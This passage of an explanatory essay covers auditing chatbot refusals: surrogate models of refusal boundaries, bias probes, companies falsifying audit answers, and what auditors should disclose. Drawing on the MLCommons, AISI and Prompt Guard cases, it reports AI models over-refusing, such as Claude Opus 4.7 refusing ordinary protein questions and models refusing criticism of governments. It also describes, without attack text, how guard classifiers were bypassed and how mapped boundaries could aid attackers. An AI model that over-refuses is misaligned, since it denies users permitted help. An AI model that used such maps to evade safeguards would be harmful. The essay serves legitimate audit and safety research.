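provided *N* is larger than *B*. Take two groups of 1,000 requests each, with refusal rates of 34% and 14%. The company could widen the gap by refusing the 660 requests that it now answers in the first group, and answering the 140 that it now refuses in the second, so *N* is 800. An auditor who checked the 400 most useful requests would still leave room for the gap to grow by 40 points, from 20 to 60. Checking 400 at random would leave room for about 64 more points. Only by checking all 800 could the auditor rule out any widening.

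This calculation assumes the company can do anything that doesn't contradict the recorded answers. When Verma and colleagues limited it to ordinary kinds of model, the effects were much smaller. On the data about criminal defendants, a company restricted to one simple kind of linear model could barely widen its gap once the auditor had checked about 50 records. They analyze only a single audit and leave repeated audits to future work.

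### Learning the gap without the model

An auditor may be able to get a strong guarantee without learning a full copy of the model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, September 2026) proposes that the auditor learn only how the model's treatment of the groups differs. Each query contains one request from each group, and the company returns only the difference between the model's decisions. With two groups, it would return 1 if the model refuses only the first request, −1 if it refuses only the second, and 0 if it refuses both or neither. The average over many random pairs estimates the gap between the groups' refusal rates.

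Ajarra and Basu's method trains a model of these differences, called a bias probe, and queries only pairs on which the remaining candidate probes disagree. They prove that in some cases this takes a limited number of queries, even though no limited number is enough to reconstruct the underlying model. Auditors can also use the probe to find where a gap is largest. Among the defendants, for instance, the disparity varied with the number of earlier arrests.

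The method was accurate on small data sets. Its estimate of the gap between two groups of defendants was off by about 0.002 percentage points, compared with 0.005 for Yan and Zhang's method, though both errors are too small to matter. On a data set about school pupils, the error was about 0.7 points. After 1,000 queries, the method generally beat both plain sampling and reconstruction, except that reconstruction sometimes had almost no error because it identified the exact model from a finite list of candidates.

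Ajarra and Basu also prove that, given a list of candidate models and a limit on the number of comparisons, deciding whether some set of comparisons could tell all the candidates apart is NP-complete. This gives limited protection against someone trying to recover the model, because it concerns the worst case and exact identification, while a thief might accept an approximate copy and make a few extra queries. An approximate solution may be easy to find even when a related exact problem is NP-complete, as with Lowd and Meek's spam filters.

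Their experiments on leakage have a similar limitation. Their theory measures leakage by how many candidate models the answers rule out. If 20 of 1,000 candidates remain, the auditor has learned log₂(1,000/20), or about 5.6 bits, about which one is the company's. They report much lower leakage than with reconstruction, but they mainly compare the two by counting the individual verdicts the company hands over, and a comparison query hands over none directly.

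An auditor can often work out the individual verdicts from a comparison, however. A result of 1 reveals that the target refused the first request and answered the second. Only a result of 0 leaves the verdicts unknown. With refusal rates of 34% and 14%, about 38% of random pairs would give a result other than 0, so 1,000 comparisons would reveal about 770 individual verdicts. That is fewer than the 2,000 the auditor would get by sending the same requests separately, but someone could still train a surrogate on them.

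The method held up well when the company falsified some results. On the defendants' data, with a 40% chance of an attack on each answer, a robust version of the method had an average error of 2.1 points, up from 1.9 without attacks. The error of reconstruction rose from zero to 7.4 points, and the company concealed its unfairness in one run out of five. The robust version asks about several similar pairs and takes the most common result, which works only if the chance of a false answer stays below one half for every query. A company that always lied about one subject would break this assumption, and the most common result could then be false.

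### What carries over to refusals

These theorems concern models that give a fixed yes or no, and most of the experiments used tables with a modest number of columns. A chatbot's refusals are partly random, which makes false answers harder to prove. If an honest target changes its verdict on 4% of requests from one run to the next, there is a 56% chance that at least one of 20 check questions will show a mismatch. The detection formula treats any mismatch as proof of cheating, so an auditor who applied it to chatbots with that error rate would accuse most honest companies.

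The auditor can instead compare refusal rates by sending the same requests through the official audit channel and through ordinary accounts. If 4% of answers change at random when a request is repeated, about 380 requests sent both ways would measure the difference between the two rates to within 2 percentage points. This would expose a company that was noticeably more lenient with auditors. It wouldn't expose two changed answers in 400, a difference of half a point, because measuring to within half a point would take more than 6,000 requests. The auditor's accounts would also have to resemble those of other users, which is difficult with templated requests and under the limits that companies place on accounts.

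Consistency with the recorded answers is also a weaker requirement when the target's responses are random. If the target refused a request once, and its chance of refusing was one half, a later version that answers the request is still consistent with that refusal. The record of an audit therefore constrains a chatbot company even less than Yan and Zhang's definition assumes.

The negative results probably apply to chatbots too. Language models are flexible enough to memorise long lists of exceptions, and a company can use a separate filter to change verdicts on particular requests. An auditor also rarely knows how the whole system works, which is enough, according to the 2024 result, to remove any advantage over random sampling. An audit of a few thousand requests cannot guarantee how a chatbot will treat other requests next month.

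Real changes usually follow a pattern, whereas the worst case assumes a company that wants to change its verdicts in whatever way the audit allows. For example, Claude Opus 4.7's new refusals in biology were nearly all about ordinary human proteins, and a new random sample that included such prompts would have easily revealed the change. For refusals, repeated audits with fresh requests at unpredictable times are a more realistic protection than a guarantee from a single audit. They limit how long a change can go unnoticed, though they can't prevent a company from changing its model.

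Hidden audit sets suit refusals fairly well, because a company can easily run a list of 100,000 requests through its own system. Bias probes are harder to adapt. Chatbots don't offer comparison queries, so the company would have to build a special channel for them. Comparisons also reduce the number of queries needed only if the model belongs to a limited class, because a model that can produce any pattern of verdicts can produce any pattern of differences too. Averaging random comparisons would still work, but measuring a gap between 14% and 34% to within 2 points would take about 3,300 of them, which is no less work than sending 3,300 requests about each group. The benefit would be that the company reveals fewer verdicts.

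An ordinary surrogate could also help detect cheating. Suppose an auditor trains one on replies to ordinary accounts, and it agrees with the target on 95% of requests. In an honest audit of 200 requests, the auditor would expect the surrogate to disagree with about 10 of the company's answers. If the company falsified 15 answers to hide the gap between 14% and 34%, the auditor would expect about 23 or 24 disagreements, which would be very unlikely by chance. This test requires the surrogate to be just as accurate on the audited requests, and it would miss a company that changed only two answers.

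Such a check works best if the company doesn't have the surrogate. Godinot and colleagues cite earlier work in which auditors could detect manipulation by using what they already knew about the right answers, as long as the company didn't know exactly what they knew. A company with a copy of the auditor's surrogate could look for requests on which the surrogate's prediction was wrong, and falsify those answers first.

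## What to publish and who should receive it

A company that obtains an auditor's surrogate can use it to cheat more safely, and attackers can read whatever the auditor publishes. But readers who can't see the surrogate, the requests or the verdicts have to take the auditor's word for the result. The auditor therefore has to decide how much to release and to whom, with several options between releasing everything and releasing nothing.

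### Five things an auditor can release

| Output | What readers can check | What an attacker could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rates by topic | Whether the rates support the auditor's conclusions | Which topics and products have the weakest safeguards |
| Harmless test requests, with verdicts | Whether the requests are harmless, and whether the target still refuses them | Very little |
| Examples near the boundary | Which differences between requests change the verdict | Harmful requests that the target answers, and hints for writing more |
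| The surrogate | What it predicts for requests the auditor never tried | The same, without the company noticing |
| Live access to the target | Whether the target behaves as the auditor reported | Whether an attack works |

The risk doesn't rise steadily down the table. For example, anyone with an account already has live access, so the only decision there is who gets it without the usual limits and bans.

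Comparing refusal rates between products can show an attacker which one is weakest, even though refusal rates look like the safest output to publish. Suppose one of eight chatbots answers one in ten requests about weapons, and the other seven each answer one in 1,000. An attacker who picked a chatbot at random for each attempt would need about 75 attempts on average to get an answer, while one who had seen the rates would need 10.

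MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, withheld figures of this kind in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight open models on eleven kinds of harm. It gives an overall grade for each model and pooled rates across all eight for each kind of harm, but not each model's results on each kind of harm. Accuracy was another reason to withhold those results. The test had only 24 underlying prompts for each kind of harm, so a model's failure rate of 19% would have a margin of error of about 16 points, even before counting the automated grader's mistakes.

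In an audit of over-refusal, readers most need to see the harmless test requests, because the audit's complaint fails if the requests weren't harmless. The main drawback of publishing them is that a developer can train its model to answer those requests and change nothing else. An auditor could divide the requests into a public practice set and a private test set, as MLCommons does with the prompts for its general safety benchmark.

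Examples near the boundary carry more risk, mostly when they are harmful requests that the target answers, because those are working attacks. An auditor can send these to the company and publish the harmless requests that the target refuses, which are evidence of over-refusal and give an attacker little to work with.

Readers may not need the surrogate either. They can recompute a corrected refusal rate from the surrogate's predictions for the pool of requests and the target's verdicts on the random sample. The auditor can publish these numbers by topic without the text of the requests. Publishing the text too would undo much of the protection, because anyone could then train a copy on the pairs of requests and labels. Reuter and Schulze needed only 10,000 such pairs.

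### Two arguments about secrecy

Computer scientists say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) reconciles these seemingly contradictory slogans by asking how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The answers depend on assumptions that people who use either slogan rarely state.

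| Subject of the premise | The case for secrecy | The case for disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | The release tells them something they would not have found | They know it already or would soon find it |
| Defenders | They learn little from it or can't fix the problem | They learn about the problem and fix it |
| The fix | It arrives too late or reaches too few people | It reaches everyone who needs it |
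| The public | People can manage without knowing the rule | People need to know the rule that affects them |

Swire identifies the assumptions about attackers, defenders and how the fix spreads. The assumption about the public comes from research on people subject to a classifier's decisions.

People can also make either case to hide other motives. Swire's follow-up article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates a company's security reasons for secrecy from its commercial ones. A company that objects to a map of its refusals may fear attackers, embarrassment or both. In 2004 the US Department of Homeland Security wanted telephone companies' reports of network failures kept secret, in case terrorists used them to choose targets, but the reports could also show which companies ran unreliable networks. Schneier (2004) discussed this example in *The Non-Security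 of Secrecy* and argued that secrecy usually gives only a false sense of security.

### Whether attackers would find the gap anyway

Swire argues that secrecy works best against a first attack, and much less well when attackers can easily probe a defence many times and learn from each attempt. A chatbot with no limits on use would be an extreme example, and AISI's cheap automated search came close to it because its accounts were exempt from bans. Companies that close suspicious accounts make probing harder, which restores some of the value of secrecy.

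Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publishing a result most helps people who are skilled enough to use it but not to discover it. Who these people are depends on what is released. Turning a research paper into a working tool takes a fair amount of skill, but a trained model with simple instructions helps people who could never have built one. A downloadable surrogate would therefore help many more attackers than a description of how an auditor trained it.

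Shevlane and Dafoe ask researchers to choose the rule they would want their whole field to follow. They reject the common excuse that a risky result is safe to publish because someone else will soon publish it anyway. Their rule is a good test for surrogates. Releasing one surrogate may do little harm, because it goes out of date when the company updates its model. But if every auditor released one after every update, attackers would always have a current copy.

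### How quickly a developer can close a gap

Disclosure works well for ordinary software because a developer can often write a patch within weeks and send it to everyone. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that it works as well for AI, since misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

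Refusals are partly like software, in that a company hosting its own chatbot can change the safeguards for every user at once. Finding a change that works is harder. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports that AISI's kind of attack still got past Anthropic's classifier three months after publication. Delaying publication by a few weeks is probably enough for a single prompt that the company can block, but not for a general weakness.

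Companies can't withdraw an open model from people who have already downloaded it, so a published gap remains in those copies. All eight models in the MLCommons test were open, which strengthened the case for withholding details.

None of this is a reason to delay reports of over-refusal, which give attackers nothing to use.

### Whether people need to know the rule

People who don't know a rule may fail to satisfy it even when they deserve to pass. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) studied this with loan applications in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*. Applicants can look better on paper, for instance by holding more credit cards, without becoming more likely to repay. A bank that expects this will raise its standard for approval.

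Suppose a bank wants to lend to people with a true credit score of at least 650. Applicants can raise their scores by up to 50 points, so the bank sets the cutoff at 700. If applicants know the cutoff, those who start at 650 or above will reach it and get a loan. Now suppose they have to guess, and they all guess 680. Those who start between 650 and 680 raise their scores only to 680, and those between 680 and 700 see no need to raise theirs. The guess was wrong only about scores from 680 to 700, but the bank turns down every good borrower who started between 650 and 700.

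Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy the price of opacity:

err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*).

*f* is the bank's rule, *f̂* is the applicants' estimate of it, and err is the share of applicants the bank misjudges when they respond to the rule named second. The applicants' estimate is itself a surrogate, and small errors in it can have large effects, as in the example. The price can also be negative, because applicants' mistakes sometimes cancel out the bank's.

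To measure the effect of secrecy, they simulated applicants using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American lending website. Secrecy lowered the bank's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few past decisions, and by about 4 points even when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had seen few decisions, roughly half of the good applicants who would have succeeded under an open rule failed under a secret one. Applicants with few connections on the site did worse because they had fewer decisions to learn from. The simulated applicants followed a formula, so these effects may differ in size for real people.

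Chatbot users face a similar problem. When a chatbot refuses a biologist's question, the biologist has to guess whether to reword it, explain its purpose or give up, while a colleague who knows someone at the company may simply ask them. People sometimes work together to build a surrogate for a secret rule. In Germany, the OpenSCHUFA project collected data from volunteers to try to reconstruct the country's main credit score.

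The argument is weaker for dangerous subjects because the price of opacity counts every mistake equally. A bank may lose about as much by making one bad loan as by refusing one good one. But answering a request for help with a biological weapon could do far more harm than refusing thousands of legitimate questions. Users also don't need to know exactly where the refusal boundary lies. The biologist needs to know which kinds of question the chatbot refuses and how to apply for an exception, and the company can explain both without revealing where its safeguards fail.

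### What happened when companies published their guards

Several companies have released guard classifiers that anyone can download and study, which is the nearest thing to an experiment on publishing a refusal boundary. Meta released the weights of its first such model with *Llama Guard* (2023) and encouraged researchers to develop and adapt it. Google followed with a family of guards, described in *ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024). *ShieldGemma* lists the guards' limitations, including excessive caution and a tendency to change a verdict when a text names a different identity group, but doesn't list the risk that attackers will study the weights.

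*Prompt Guard 86M* is Meta's documentation for a small model that detects attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. In it, Meta warned that attackers could use the open release to design inputs that mislead the model. Meta still considered the model worth using because less motivated attackers rely on familiar techniques that are easy to detect, and every attacker also has to get past the chatbot itself.

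Outside researchers soon found a simple way past the guard and reported it to Meta, which was working on a fix, according to SC Media. A description of the flaw also appeared on a public page for Meta's models before the fix was ready. Meta later released a successor hardened against known kinds of bypass. On Meta's private test, at a 1% false alarm rate, the new guard caught 97.5% of attacks and the old one caught 21.2%. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* still warns that attackers may develop ways around the new guard.

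The episode supports the assumption that disclosure helps defenders, since outsiders found a flaw and Meta produced a better guard. It gives less support to the assumption that the fix reaches everyone. Hugging Face, the website that hosts both models, has shown 29,428 monthly downloads for the older guard and 18,649 for its replacement. Some downloads may be for research, and the two counts may come from different months, but many people evidently kept downloading the weaker version.

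*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a different kind of guard, which applies a policy written by each developer to each text. Downloading the weights therefore doesn't give someone the boundary of any particular product, because that also depends on the policy. OpenAI has not released the more accurate version it uses internally. On a test that required correct verdicts under several policies at once, that version scored 52.2% and the larger of the public versions scored 46.3%.

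In an accompanying report, *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), OpenAI says that resistance to jailbreaks matters less for these models because the company doesn't recommend them for conversations with users. Its jailbreak tests measured whether an attacker could get the models to write forbidden content. They did not measure whether an attacker could get the models to misclassify a request, which is what someone trying to get past a guard would want.

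Open guards have clearly helped auditors. Yao and colleagues, for example, used Llama Guard to score chatbots' replies, and others can repeat the scoring with the same model. Meta reports in *Llama Guard 4 12B* that its newest version catches 69% of harmful English replies and wrongly flags 11% of safe ones, and anyone can look for the requests that led to those errors.

There seems to be no documented case of someone using a published guard to get dangerous help from a chatbot. This is only mildly reassuring, since an attacker who studies a guard on their own computer leaves no trace. Publishing a good surrogate of one company's deployed safeguards could be riskier than publishing a general guard, because the surrogate would imitate the boundary that an attacker wants to cross.

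Such a release would be permanent. ROOST, a non-profit that worked with OpenAI on its guard, praises the model in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* as a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". Permanence helps people who build on a guard, but it is a drawback if a release turns out to help attackers. An auditor who is unsure could put the surrogate on a website that limits and records its use. Users might still copy it, but the auditor could shut the site down.

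### How the AI Security Institute released its attack

AISI warned Anthropic and OpenAI about its attack several weeks before publishing a paper on it. The paper describes the general approach, the success rates and the cost. Davies and colleagues left out significant details of the algorithm and released no code or working attack text. They expected that anyone who wanted to use the attack on a real system would need to do substantial further research to fill in the missing details.

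AISI published because it thought defenders, including those who protect systems other than chatbots, should know about this class of attack. It also advised companies to look for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone. Defenders can act on that advice without the code, so AISI could publish the part most useful for defence and withhold much of what an attacker would need. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest giving releases this kind of defensive bias.

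The drawback is that most readers can't check the result. Both companies partly made up for this by confirming that their classifiers had failed, and companies have little reason to invent a failure of their own products. An auditor who reports over-refusal can't count on the same confirmation, because a company may dispute whether a refusal was wrong.

Smaller teams have made different choices. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of attacks over several turns of conversation, withholds the successful prompts, but researchers can request them from its author to replicate the work. The author did not notify the companies because the general weakness was already well known. This approach was reasonable, but sharing prompts on request leaves one person to decide who counts as a genuine researcher.

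### Political speech and weapons

On the arguments so far, what to publish and who should receive it depend on the subject. Disclosure is easiest to justify for over-refusal of political speech. The Oversight Board found that models refuse more criticism of repressive governments. This affects what people can say about those in power, so the public has an interest in knowing exactly which criticism the models refuse. The requests are lawful, and companies can correct a refusal without opening a dangerous gap.

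A propagandist could use a detailed political map to find out which requests for misleading text get through. But the map would only save them some effort, because people can write propaganda without a chatbot, and other chatbots may refuse much less of it. Two models in *DeflectBench*, for example, almost never refused requests for misleading arguments. An auditor could therefore publish the requests, the verdicts and probably a surrogate trained only on political requests. Before releasing the surrogate, the auditor should check privately that it can't also predict refusals about weapons.

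For weapons, Maple and colleagues considered the worst realistic harm of each disclosure rather than the typical harm, because nobody can take back a published result. They asked how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether it could be undone, whether the content has a lawful use, and whether attackers mainly lack information or materials. Disclosures about weapons of mass destruction did badly on these questions because the harm could be catastrophic and getting specialised knowledge is one of the main obstacles for attackers. MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed about these weapons than rates pooled across all the models in a benchmark.

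The severity of a subject doesn't by itself determine whether results should be published. Child sexual exploitation was the only category in the test with no lawful use, and MLCommons examined it just as closely. But child-safety experts advised that organisations that respond to such abuse would benefit from results for each model. MLCommons now expects to publish them once it can report their margins of error.

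The hardest subjects are those where legitimate questions closely resemble dangerous ones. When Claude Opus 4.7 began refusing questions about ordinary human proteins, researchers had good reason to want the details, but a map of biology refusals could also show which questions about dangerous organisms the model answers. An auditor could have a biosecurity expert check the refusal rates and harmless questions before publishing them, and keep the surrogate and any harmful examples private. Readers could then confirm the over-refusal without learning how well the safeguards work against real threats.

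### Deeper access for a few auditors

Someone still has to check the safeguards on dangerous subjects, but a few vetted auditors could do this without a public surrogate. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that black-box access is too limited for auditing. For instance, an auditor with only this access can't study the filters separately from the model, and a company can tailor its replies to tests it knows about.

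Auditors can get two kinds of deeper access. White-box access lets them examine a model's weights and internal activity, and train it further. Outside-the-box access gives them information about how the company built and tested the system, such as documentation, training data and internal test results.

With white-box access, an auditor of refusals could run a million requests through the company's actual guard classifier and read its scores, without having to correct for a surrogate's errors. The auditor could also use the methods that rely on a model's internal activations to estimate how often very rare failures occur. With the company's records, the auditor could find out whether an update caused a sudden change like the ones AI Watchman detected, instead of guessing from the date.

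Deeper access also risks leaks, and a leak of the model's weights could be worse than a leak of a surrogate. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like on the model without being able to copy it. They also propose secure rooms and legal agreements like those auditors use in other industries. A surrogate on an auditor's laptop is only as secure as the laptop, but under these arrangements the auditor would leave with results and no working copy of the boundary.

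*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for keeping black-box tests as well. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that such tests carry fewer risks and measure how a system behaves in practice. Testing behaviour in practice is particularly important for refusals, because users face the whole service, including thresholds and account rules that aren't in any model's weights. A vetted auditor should therefore also test the public product, preferably through accounts that the company can't recognise.

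Sharing with auditors was still limited in 2026. AISI was exempt from bans, but its attack otherwise used only what an ordinary user could see. MLCommons reserves its full records for authorised auditors and researchers. One of its member organisations has reviewed how it implemented the attacks, though a member is less independent than an outside reviewer.

Under vetted access, readers also have to trust people they didn't choose. Casper and colleagues want auditors to state what access they had and what methods they used, so that readers can judge how much a clean result means. An auditor can also publish the harmless half of the test in full so that anyone can repeat it. If outsiders get the same refusal rates, they have some reason to trust the team's work on the withheld half. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the withheld requests and verdicts would let a later reviewer confirm that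 nobody has altered them.
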